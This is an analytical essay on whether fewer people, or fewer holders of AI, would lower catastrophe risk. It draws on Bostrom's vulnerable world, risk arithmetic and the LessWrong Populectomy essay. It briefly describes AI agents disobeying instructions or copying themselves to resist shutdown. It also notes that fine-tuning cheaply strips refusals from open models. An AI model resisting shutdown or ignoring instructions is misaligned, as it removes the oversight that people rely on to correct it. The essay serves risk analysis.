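# Population Size, Concentrated Power and the Risk of AI Catastrophe

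## What the claim says and how fewer actors could lower risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people used to do by thinking, such as writing, programming and planning. Some of the harms people fear from it, such as fraud and lost jobs, are familiar. An AI catastrophe would be larger, on the scale of mass death, human extinction or the lasting loss of most people's say over their future. Researchers disagree about how likely that is and what would make it less likely. Some argue that the danger would shrink if there were fewer people, or if fewer people controlled the technology.

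The population claim is that a smaller humanity would be safer because it would contain fewer potential attackers, governments could watch and govern it more easily, and it could live well on weaker AI that never came close to catastrophic capability (the safety margin argument). The control claim is that, with no change in population, humanity is safer if a few companies, one state or one international body controls the most powerful AI, and everyone else does without it or uses it on the controller's terms. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

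### Population, actors and deciders

Three numbers are easy to confuse here. The population is about eight billion people. The actors are the people, groups, companies and states that hold a dangerous technology and can each decide alone how to use it. The deciders are the people who must agree before anything happens that affects everyone. Power becomes more concentrated as the number of deciders falls.

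Any of these can fall while another rises. Under a world dictator, the population could double while one person still made the decisions. A village of a hundred people would be in enormous danger, despite its tiny population, if every adult owned a bomb that could destroy it. A plague that killed half of humanity would probably leave the number of nuclear-armed states unchanged. A company that publishes the files of a powerful AI model can add thousands of actors within hours, with no change in the population.

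According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

None of those figures is quite the relevant number of actors. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet depends on a company that can refuse a request, log it or close the account, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run, does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot recall such a model after releasing it, and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where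 nobody is monitoring. So the number of actors could stay near a handful or climb towards the number of people with a good enough computer, depending on how dangerous the freely available models become.

### Which risks the numbers affect

The most obvious risk is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a small sect asks a model how to make a virus more contagious. In a loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them, in ways people cannot stop, and this can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a system might copy itself to other computers and keep running after its developer has tried to shut it down. Drawing on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. By July 2026, the United Nations panel was more concerned. It found no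 scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they had not.

Proliferation is growth in the number of actors who hold a dangerous capability. Nuclear weapons, for example, spread from one state in 1945 to nine today. More holders means more chances of misuse and, less obviously, a greater risk of losing control of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that every additional actor able to do frontier AI development is another party that would have to join a coordinated pause. Ten developers might agree to stop when a system looks dangerous, but ten thousand probably would not.

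The strength of the case for restriction depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. A web browser that updates itself every few weeks is fairly easy to defend, but a power grid running on old software is harder, since the attacker needs only one overlooked hole and the defender has to find them all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology should spread widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours catastrophic attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours attackers, above all in biology and critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyberattacks.

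The balance between offence and defence in a technology may change with investment. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses simple models of ground invasions and attacks on software flaws, in which growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. This could weaken the population claim, because a society that shrank might also spend less on defence and return to the range where attackers do better. This is only a possibility, since the result concerns investment rather than population.

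### The arithmetic

Suppose that N actors could each cause a catastrophe, that each has the same probability p of doing so in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that one particular actor does nothing catastrophic is 1 − p. The chance that all of them do nothing is (1 − p)^N. So the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this formula to model how long civilisations last. The same reasoning underlies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future technology could make civilisation very easy to destroy. The table sets p at one in a billion for illustration only, since nobody has measured such a number.

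| Actors (N) | Chance in one year | Chance over a century | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 99.97% | practically 100% | about a month |
| 800 million | 55% | practically 100% | about ten months |
| 8 million | 0.8% | 55% | about 87 years |
| 8,000 | 0.0008% | 0.08% | about 87,000 years |

If every living person were an actor, catastrophe within the year would be nearly certain, even though each person is very unlikely to cause one. Removing nine in ten actors would still leave a catastrophe that year more likely than not. A further hundredfold cut would lower the yearly risk to 0.8%, but that still compounds to 55% over a century.

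Sotos shows that when p is small, the time until a catastrophe is as likely as not to have happened is about 0.7 divided by N × p. Because only the product matters, making each actor ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe gives the same delay as removing nine actors in ten.

N in the formula also counts actors, not total population. Sotos put it at about two in his day, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have a better-than-even chance of surviving a thousand years, each leader's yearly p could be no more than 0.035%. By the same formula, 700,000 people at one in a billion each are as dangerous as the two leaders at that limit. Sotos feared that biotechnology would raise N by spreading the skills needed to cause a catastrophe. He counted about 1.5 million author names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, some 180,000 of them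 on five or more articles. With a million actors, even a p of one in a billion gives a 1% chance that civilisation ends within ten years. If N grows by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years drops to roughly 190. Sotos would also count machine intelligences in N if they had the means to end civilisation, so N might not be small in a society of eight million people and a hundred million autonomous AI systems.

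People may not all have the same p. An average of one in a billion across eight billion people could come from 8,000 people who each have a yearly chance of one in a thousand, with everyone else having none. The risk in the first year is still 99.97%. Cutting the population at random by 90% would leave about 800 of the dangerous people and a yearly risk of 55%, as in the table. Keeping the technology away from all 8,000 would remove the risk entirely. It is unclear whether anyone could identify them in advance, but controls on access can at least target them, unlike a general fall in population.

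Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to actors who all want the common good but sometimes misjudge it. Each actor estimates an initiative's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. In their worked example, the initiative is harmful by an amount equal to the typical size of the error. A single actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. Similarly, many landowners could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and one of them, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm.

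### What the formula leaves out

Real actors are not independent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that institutions that rely on the same models, infrastructure or decision procedures may fail together. Suppose eight million people all use one AI system with a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic fault. Cutting the number of users to eight leaves the risk at 1%, because the chance of a fault doesn't depend on how many people use the system. Imitation also breaks independence, because a failed attack can give other people the idea.

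Actors also stop one another by reporting a neighbour, patching a security hole, making a vaccine or refusing to join in. On the figures above, a society of 800 million actors that stops 99 of every 100 attempts has the same yearly risk, 0.8%, as a society of eight million that stops none. So the case for smaller numbers depends on whether defence weakens more slowly than attack as the population shrinks. We can't tell that from the formula, and I think it is the most important thing to find out about any real proposal.

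The formula also leaves out the size of the harm, since it counts a catastrophe only as happening or not. It treats p as constant, but p may well rise as N falls. When millions of people share a capability, they can respond and limit the damage any one of them does. Somebody who alone controls the strongest AI in the world faces no comparable resistance.

The assumption that the first catastrophe ends everything also matters. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013) that doesn't make this assumption. It starts with ten billion people, a population growing by 2% a year, and gives each person a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half of humanity. Cooper found that this civilisation lasts 8,000 years on average before fewer than 4,000 people remain. These figures imply about a thousand attacks a year at first, so the population presumably crashes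 early, leaving so few attackers that it can recover between attacks. This gives some support to the population claim, but the smaller population results from mass death, so hardly anyone would want to act on it.

### A hundred holders or one

Reducing the number of actors from eight billion to a hundred removes nearly all the risk in the table. A further reduction to one lowers the risk by almost nothing and may remove the people who could have corrected a mistake.

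Suppose a hundred well-meaning actors hold a dangerous technology, each with the 16% error rate from the earlier example. If any of them can act alone, at least one will almost certainly make the wrong decision. A single holder would be wrong 16% of the time. If the hundred can act only by majority vote, and their errors are independent, the group will almost never make the wrong decision. Bostrom and colleagues connect this with Condorcet's jury theorem, the result that a large group of moderately reliable judges is very reliable when it pools its judgements. In the terms used above, the hundred voters are one actor with a hundred deciders. The safest arrangement in this toy example therefore has few actors but many deciders, which is very different from rule by a few people.

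The voting rule can also block good decisions. If all hundred deciders must consent, any one of them has a veto, like the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could block an agreement to halt dangerous AI development. And if all hundred take their advice from the same AI system, their judgments are not independent.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world with one top-level decision-maker and no rival able to resist it. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, so it can have one decider or billions. A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that rival powers cannot solve between them, but it could also turn bad. Today a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose its people to emigration, face intervention from abroad, or see a better example next door. Bostrom observes that a bad singleton would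 face none of these pressures, and that good enough surveillance might make it permanent. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that later people can no longer change. An example would be a ruling family whose AI police detect every conspiracy and never change sides. The United Nations panel raises a nearer version of this worry, that concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

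Lowering one risk can raise another. Barnett and Scher rate several possible futures on four dangers. They give a single American government project a low risk of misuse, because few people would have access, but high risks of loss of control, war and harmful lock-in. A future much like the present, with lightly regulated private companies, gets high ratings for misuse and loss of control and medium ratings for war and lock-in. These are the judgements of two researchers who openly favour a global halt, not measurements. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss, since the American project has far fewer actors and they rate only misuse as less likely.

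### Questions for any proposal

Anyone who claims that smaller numbers would make AI safer should therefore specify whether they mean a smaller population, fewer actors or fewer deciders. They should also say which risks would fall and which would rise, rather than refer to "catastrophe" in general, because misuse and lock-in can move in opposite directions. Finally, they should explain how the reduction would happen. Voluntary family planning, an export control, a treaty and a military seizure of rival laboratories might lead to similar numbers, but they take different lengths of time and do different amounts of harm in the process.

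Finally, some of these changes would be harder to undo than others. One reason to restrict early is that a government can repeal a licensing rule that turns out too strict, while nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. But the restrictions could also make a ruler too powerful to remove. And a population that has fallen by nine-tenths would need more than a century to recover, even if it grew by 2% a year.

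## Bostrom's vulnerable world: many possible attackers and universal surveillance

Inventions are even harder to undo than policies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares them to balls that humanity draws from an urn and cannot put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, and Bostrom thinks this is due more to luck than to careful policy.

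Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

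The default condition has three parts:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Every state forbids murder, for example, and murders still happen.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
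- There is a large population of actors with a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might look like. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's version, Szilard finds that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

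Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and every explanation would spread the secret. If he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the government was hiding, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. Before long, nihilists, extortionists and people who were just curious would be destroying cities. Governments would confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, reward informants and perhaps execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

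In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until too little of society remains for anyone to assemble a bomb. The survivors would be fewer, and they would be safe from this technology because they had lost the ability to build it. The danger would return once their descendants relearned how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

### The apocalyptic residual and population size

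Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, though nobody has measured the share. His figure would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, 800 in a world of 800 million and eight in a world of eight million. Only those who can get the technology are a threat, but in the easy nukes scenario almost everyone can.

The number of attackers falls with population, but whether this makes anyone safer depends on the weapon. Suppose each attacker can bomb one city and kill 150,000 people. With one attacker per million people, the attackers together kill 15% of the population, which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation. This is true whether the population is eight billion or eight million, as long as people still live in cities, because the number of attackers shrinks in proportion to the number of potential victims.

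A contagious disease is different, since a single release could reach nearly everyone. The population would have to be so small that it probably contained no attackers. If one person in a million would attack, that means well under a million people, and even then any new generation could produce an attacker. I think this is a serious problem for the population claim, because a smaller population may not help at all against bombs, and it helps against a sufficiently bad disease only when humanity has nearly disappeared.

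### Mistakes by well-meaning people

Someone with good intentions could also reveal the secret of easy nukes. A physicist might publish it to show that the ban was futile, or so that more people could work on defences. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone, as with the rabbits in Australia.

Suppose that each physicist who knows the secret has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. If only one physicist knows, there is a 95% chance that the secret stays safe. If the physicists decide independently, that chance falls to about 50% with fourteen of them and 0.6% with a hundred. For a hundred physicists to be as safe as one, each would need to have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of making this mistake.

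Bostrom mentions a real case of someone who published for reasons like these. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an article by Howard Morland on the secrets of the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Morland believed secrecy was itself dangerous because it allowed the nuclear establishment to carry on as usual, so a background check for murderous intent would not have stopped him.

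Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that people in this position should counter the curse by deferring to the judgement of the group. This works well for a decision such as whether to release rabbits, but less well for secrets, because a physicist can't ask a hundred colleagues whether to reveal something without revealing it to them.

### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" illustrates only one of the four types of vulnerability Bostrom describes. The last column of this table, which is not his, gives a rough judgement of what a smaller population would change.

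| Type | Example | What goes wrong | Effect of a smaller population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Fewer attackers, but perhaps still too many |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | Little, if the same states remain |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | A great many people each do slight damage that adds up | Less total damage |
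| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden flaw that nobody intended | Little, since one experiment is enough |

If some technology made it easy to find every nuclear submarine, either side might be able to destroy the other's weapons in a safe first strike. Fear of such a strike might be enough to start a war, and halving the world's population would not remove that fear.

Strangelets are a hypothetical form of matter. If a physics experiment created them, they might convert the rest of the planet into strangelets. Analyses put the chance of this at practically nil, but experts sometimes miscalculate. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected a yield of six megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

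AI could create more than one of these vulnerabilities. Bostrom's example is a race to build superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. In such a race, which can happen with only two developers, the leader may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless.

### Restricting technology or changing motives

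One of the four ways Bostrom considers to stabilise a vulnerable world is to restrict technological development. He dismisses a general halt as unrealistic, and adds that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more favourable to avoiding particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a DNA synthesis machine. That would reduce the number of actors without changing the population. He expects such measures to buy time, but they would not solve the problem if attack had a lasting advantage over defence.

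Another option Bostrom discusses is to ensure that there is no large population of actors with a wide range of human motives. He considers doing this only by changing people's preferences, "within a more or less constant population of actors", and never suggests reducing the number of people. He does want fewer actors to decide independently, but he would achieve this by having the same people and states coordinate.

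Bostrom also doesn't expect much from changing motives. He thinks halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by 5% or 10%, rather than 50%, because nobody knows whether it would take one person or thousands to devastate civilisation with a future black ball.

As a rough calculation, suppose the number of attackers required is between one and about 8,000, a range of thirteen doublings, and is equally likely to fall within any of them. Reducing the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 then protects only against technologies in the last doubling, which account for a thirteenth of the risk, or about 8%. By the same reasoning, a 90% cut in the residual would remove about a quarter of the risk. If the cut came from a 90% fall in population, the reduction in risk would probably be smaller, because devastating a smaller population also takes fewer bombs.

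Bostrom sees more promise in special cases. When a dangerous technology is new, only specialists in certain laboratories may be able to use it, and screening them could reduce the risk for a few years. If the danger comes from a handful of states, changing the attitudes of a few could help a great deal. For example, the possibility of a safe first strike would be far less alarming if rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

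Changing motives would do little to prevent damage that millions of people cause together. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many people. If the world became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of it took a saving of 2%, the change would prevent disaster only if the action saved people between 1% and 2%.

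### Policing, world governance and the panopticon

Bostrom thinks the two remaining remedies could protect against vulnerabilities in general. The first is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. Ordinary deterrence would fail, because members of the apocalyptic residual may not care about being caught. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they have powerful reasons not to.

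Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, including hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.

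Bostrom's widely repeated cost figure is conditional. He writes that if the price of surveillance fell to about $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its economic output. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He suggests that the system might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

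Surveillance at home does little to prevent wars between states. Bostrom thinks it could just as easily make them worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their own people. If a single person anywhere could release a disease that killed billions, it also wouldn't be enough for most countries to adopt the system. A state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone. So in the worst cases, universal surveillance also requires a world authority, or one superpower strong enough to impose it. Bostrom notes that the superpower would be enough as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned. Protection against many possible attackers would then depend on the decisions of very few people.

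### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom argues that a world with black balls would have no general way to protect itself without extremely effective policing and global governance, and that this is one reason to develop such policing and governance. He does not recommend building the panopticon or say whether this reason outweighs the reasons against, about which he admits he has said very little.

Bostrom warns that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who believed that everything was on the record might become bland and conventional. A world government that fell to a bad ideology or interest group might never allow anyone to try an alternative, which would be a form of lock-in.

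He also considers a compromise in which governments build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. He worries that they couldn't build it in time after a black ball had appeared, since they might have only days or hours of warning. But he accepts that such a system would bring a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intended to use it that way. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent parties before anyone could use it. He argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. In his most permissive statement on the subject, he says that even some increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

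His practical suggestions are much more modest. They include better tracking of dangerous materials and equipment, background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, stricter checks on customers who order biological supplies, protection for whistleblowers and a stronger biological weapons convention. These measures reduce the number of people with access to dangerous materials and equipment without universal surveillance.

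### Whether defences keep up

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The scientist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which humanity is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are now. He treats the two as ends of a range and concedes that there is no ordinary way to test which end is nearer the truth.

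Nielsen also points out that the danger of an invention depends on more than physics. A virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. The colour of a ball can therefore depend on what people have already invented and built. This dependence is the best reason for hope about defence, and there is some historical evidence to support that hope. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) observes that over the past four centuries individuals gained far more power to do harm, while violence between people fell and life became much safer. Simply extrapolating from the growth of destructive power would not have predicted this.

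Societies have defended against fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, not by making matches that can't start a dangerous fire. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, reports that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. Aviation is another success, with deaths per passenger down by a factor of about fifty in fifty years. Airlines and manufacturers lose customers and money soon after a crash, so they have a strong incentive to prevent the next one. Nielsen thinks markets do much worse when the harm appears decades later, as with asbestos, or falls on outsiders, as with pollution.

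Nielsen's main doubt about defence is speed. New threats often require a response from the whole of society, which can come only as fast as institutions change, while AI may soon speed up the discovery of threats. Experts can also miss a sudden jump. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Some inventions might also defeat any defence. Nielsen's example is a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He thinks that one is implausible and worries more about tiny machines that copy themselves out of control.

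The historical record is good evidence that defences can improve for centuries, but weaker evidence about black balls, because a civilisation that had drawn one would not have survived to record it.

### The danger from the watchers

The panopticon would need many officers. If it employed one for every thousand people, it would have eight million. If one in a million of them belonged to the apocalyptic residual, that would be eight officers who knew the system's blind spots. To guard against this, Bostrom would have both AI and other people monitor the officers, but someone must control the monitors too. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise some people, enlarging the residual it was meant to contain.

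A ruler who controls the surveillance system is a bigger worry. He doesn't need to want mass destruction, only to stay in power, and the tools that detect bomb plots can also detect rebellions. Far more people have wanted to rule for life than would want to start a plague, so the watchers could become the greatest danger in the scheme.

Nielsen calls the panopticon an extreme solution and, with the Stasi and the KGB in mind, doubts that any benefit would justify it. But he notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German, and that abuses have been much rarer than he would have predicted in 2000. So he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least the freedoms people have today. The comparison has a weakness, which he partly acknowledges. Apple has no power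 of life and death over its customers, and they can switch to another phone, whereas nobody could leave a worldwide panopticon.

By 2026 Nielsen had some examples of the techniques he hoped for. A company that makes DNA could screen an order while the customer's sequence stays encrypted, and inspectors could verify facts about a nuclear weapon without learning its design. Mathematics or physics would provide the protection, so nobody would have to trust the authority in charge, which Nielsen describes as a single point of failure. But these methods can be used to check only narrow facts about particular objects. A system that watches everything people do has to interpret their behaviour, and Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe from misuse.

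### AI as a source of black balls

Bostrom mentioned AI mostly as a tool of surveillance and as one possible cause of a race between states. Nielsen's recent essays give it a larger part. In *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (2025), Nielsen argues that people pay too much attention to whether a superintelligence would escape human control. An AI that reliably did what its controller intended would still give that controller enormous power. Someone like a member of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin gas and attacked people with it in the 1990s, might ask it for a virus and get one. On this view, AI is less a single dangerous technology, or black ball in Bostrom's terms, than a way to invent technologies, including dangerous ones, much faster.

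Nielsen thinks training models to refuse dangerous requests won't be a lasting safeguard, because armies, open-source groups and others will want models without such limits, and because the limits are cheap to remove. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

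The 2026 essay adds an example from biology. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, an AI model of genetic sequences, on about 128,000 genomes, and deliberately left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model is very bad at generating human viruses. But the institute released both the model and its training code, and Nielsen considers it nearly certain that others could quickly undo the precaution by training the model on the missing viruses. Gene therapists have a legitimate reason to do so, since they use modified human viruses to carry treatments into cells.

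Nielsen thinks the world has already become more vulnerable in stages. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Now, he argues, bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at far lower cost. He considers it very likely that superintelligence would find cheap "recipes for ruin", but says people with different training have very different intuitions about this. He offers his graphs of rising danger as aids to intuition, not rigorous models, and they shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts the premise.

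A reader on the forum LessWrong, where a user reposted Nielsen's 2025 essay, raised two objections. The reader first suggested that developers could give a superintelligence the principle that it must not develop technologies faster than human institutions can handle them. People foresaw the dangers of nuclear chain reactions early, so a superintelligence should be able to foresee other dangers. This might work, but only if every sufficiently capable system followed the principle. The reader also objected that AI systems might not need a secret recipe. If they ran enough ordinary robots and infrastructure, they could together deprive people of basic necessities. This loss of control would differ from the kind Bostrom's urn suggests because it would depend on vast resources rather than on a technology that requires few.

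If Nielsen is right about the speed of discovery, the population claim is even weaker. A smaller humanity would have fewer scientists and might take longer to find a black ball by itself. But a hundred million people with a superintelligence could find one as quickly as eight billion.

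## A very small human population as a proposal: the Populectomy essay

Bostrom would reduce the number of people who decide alone how to use dangerous technology, but not the size of the human population. In the essay "Populectomy", a writer who posts on the forum LessWrong as YonatanK predicts that AI will lead a small number of people to kill most of the others. He proposes that humanity instead resist the development of AI and move without violence to a very low population with carefully chosen technology.

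YonatanK is a software developer with a graduate degree in applied moral and political philosophy, and he rates his knowledge of AI as roughly a layman's. The essay's Bluesky account, populectomy.ai (2025), was active by the end of March that year. He summarises the essay in a LessWrong post, *Populectomy.ai*. He uses the word "populectomy" for the killing he fears, not for the future he recommends.

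### Why AI might make mass killing more likely

The prediction starts from a view of why large societies exist. Killing a great many people has so far required many helpers, who don't want to die themselves. A general who plans to wipe out a neighbouring people must recruit, feed and reward an army, and his soldiers may wonder whether they will be next. So cooperating with rivals is usually a better strategy than eliminating them. YonatanK argues that if machines can do the helpers' work, this reason for cooperation disappears, and we should expect mass civilisation to disappear with it.

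YonatanK builds on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The paper argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's work, and will serve them less well once AI can do that work. YonatanK agrees but expects most people to lose their lives as well as their influence, while the few survivors remain very powerful.

An earlier post, *Winners take how much*, considers why anyone would want this. A group that could live on automated labour might see the other eight billion people only as competitors for the planet's resources. It might also tell itself that it would never need to kill again, because the survivors would only have to keep their numbers down. A sect that killed unbelievers couldn't assume this, since its own children might disagree about doctrine.

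One reader took the essay to mean that AI would have an incentive to keep human numbers low. YonatanK replied that he was writing about human incentives. The danger he describes is the misuse of obedient AI, which reliably does what its controller intends, whatever the controller's values.

Another LessWrong post, *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering competition between states. Today a government that killed its own people would lose workers, which would weaken its military and economy. If AI did most of the work, the post argues, the same people would become a cost, and a state that kept supporting them would fall behind one that didn't. A commenter thought inertia alone made this unlikely, and added that a state with fewer drones could still deter attackers with nuclear weapons. The argument also depends on states wanting only power. Many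 states spend heavily on pensioners, who neither work nor fight, but they do so partly because pensioners vote, and AI might make votes matter less.

YonatanK is surely right that the need for helpers restrains would-be mass killers, but conscience and affection restrain people too. Killing one person takes no helpers, yet most people never do it, even when they could get away with it. Conscience and affection would not vanish when AI arrived, but a single group without much conscience might be enough to carry out a mass killing. So the argument gives a good reason to think mass killing would become more likely, but not to expect it.

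A commenter on *Winners take how much* compared its reasoning with that of the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s, von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union because he was certain that war would follow once the Soviets had their own arsenal. The United States did not attack, and the war has not happened. This isn't a perfect test of YonatanK's prediction, since an American attack would have required many willing people. But it is a useful warning about arguments that mass killing is the only rational choice. Von Neumann was better at such arguments than almost anyone, and he seems to have overlooked the possibility that war would not follow.

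YonatanK's confidence has varied. In one comment, YonatanK called AI "guaranteed to be lethal for the average person", through either misuse or loss of control. Later, in *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, YonatanK (2025) argued only that even a low probability of such killing would justify work to prevent it, which is much easier to defend.

### The future YonatanK recommends

To explore what a small humanity would be like, YonatanK imagines that an asteroid is about to end life on Earth and that a few refugees can reach a New Earth, then asks how people should organise themselves so that the species continues. The scenario is useful for working out which tools, skills and laws a small society would need. It is less useful for working out how to get from eight billion people to a few million, because the asteroid kills everyone who stays. Without an asteroid, the only non-violent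 route is for people to have fewer children, and even if every couple had just one, reaching eight million would take about ten generations.

Meanwhile, resistance to AI would have to keep people safe. YonatanK points out that halting AI development would prevent both the killing he fears and a loss of control. He puts little hope in democratic policy, because he thinks AI dissolves democracy, and prefers cultural resistance that needs little coordination, such as, perhaps, refusing to work for an AI company. In a later comment, he was more hopeful about organised politics. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that small groups with a strong shared interest often defeat large groups with a weak one. On that model, YonatanK saw no reason why ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, could not win.

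This resistance doesn't depend on population. A voluntary decline would take centuries, and resistance that lasted that long would have protected eight billion people just as well. If it failed after twenty years, the decline would barely have started. A low population could therefore improve safety only in the distant future, perhaps by making it easier to keep resisting.

### The case that a small society would be safer

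The claim that fewer people would face less danger from AI comes from *Winners take how much*, where YonatanK makes it as part of a warning, not as a recommendation. He was responding to the hope that whatever stops AI from killing everyone might also stop people from using it to kill most others. He suspected the opposite. A small population, he wrote, "can more easily govern and monitor its own application of AI" and could automate on a much smaller scale, "leaving more room between AI usefulness and risk".

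On the second point, YonatanK asked in a comment whether the claim that any really useful AI is also dangerous to its operator still holds when a much smaller population needs much less from it. He thought supporting such a population wouldn't be hard, because the Earth is already "pretty good" at it.

YonatanK gives each argument only a few words, but more can be said for them. He mentions a reduction of 99.9%, which would leave about eight million people, slightly fewer than live in London. They could limit farming to the best land and fish without emptying the seas. Existing dams could supply far more electricity than they would use, as long as someone maintained them. By most estimates, a few million people lived on Earth without machines shortly before farming began, though a great many of their children died young. If one government ruled all eight million, it could ban advanced AI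 without negotiating a treaty.

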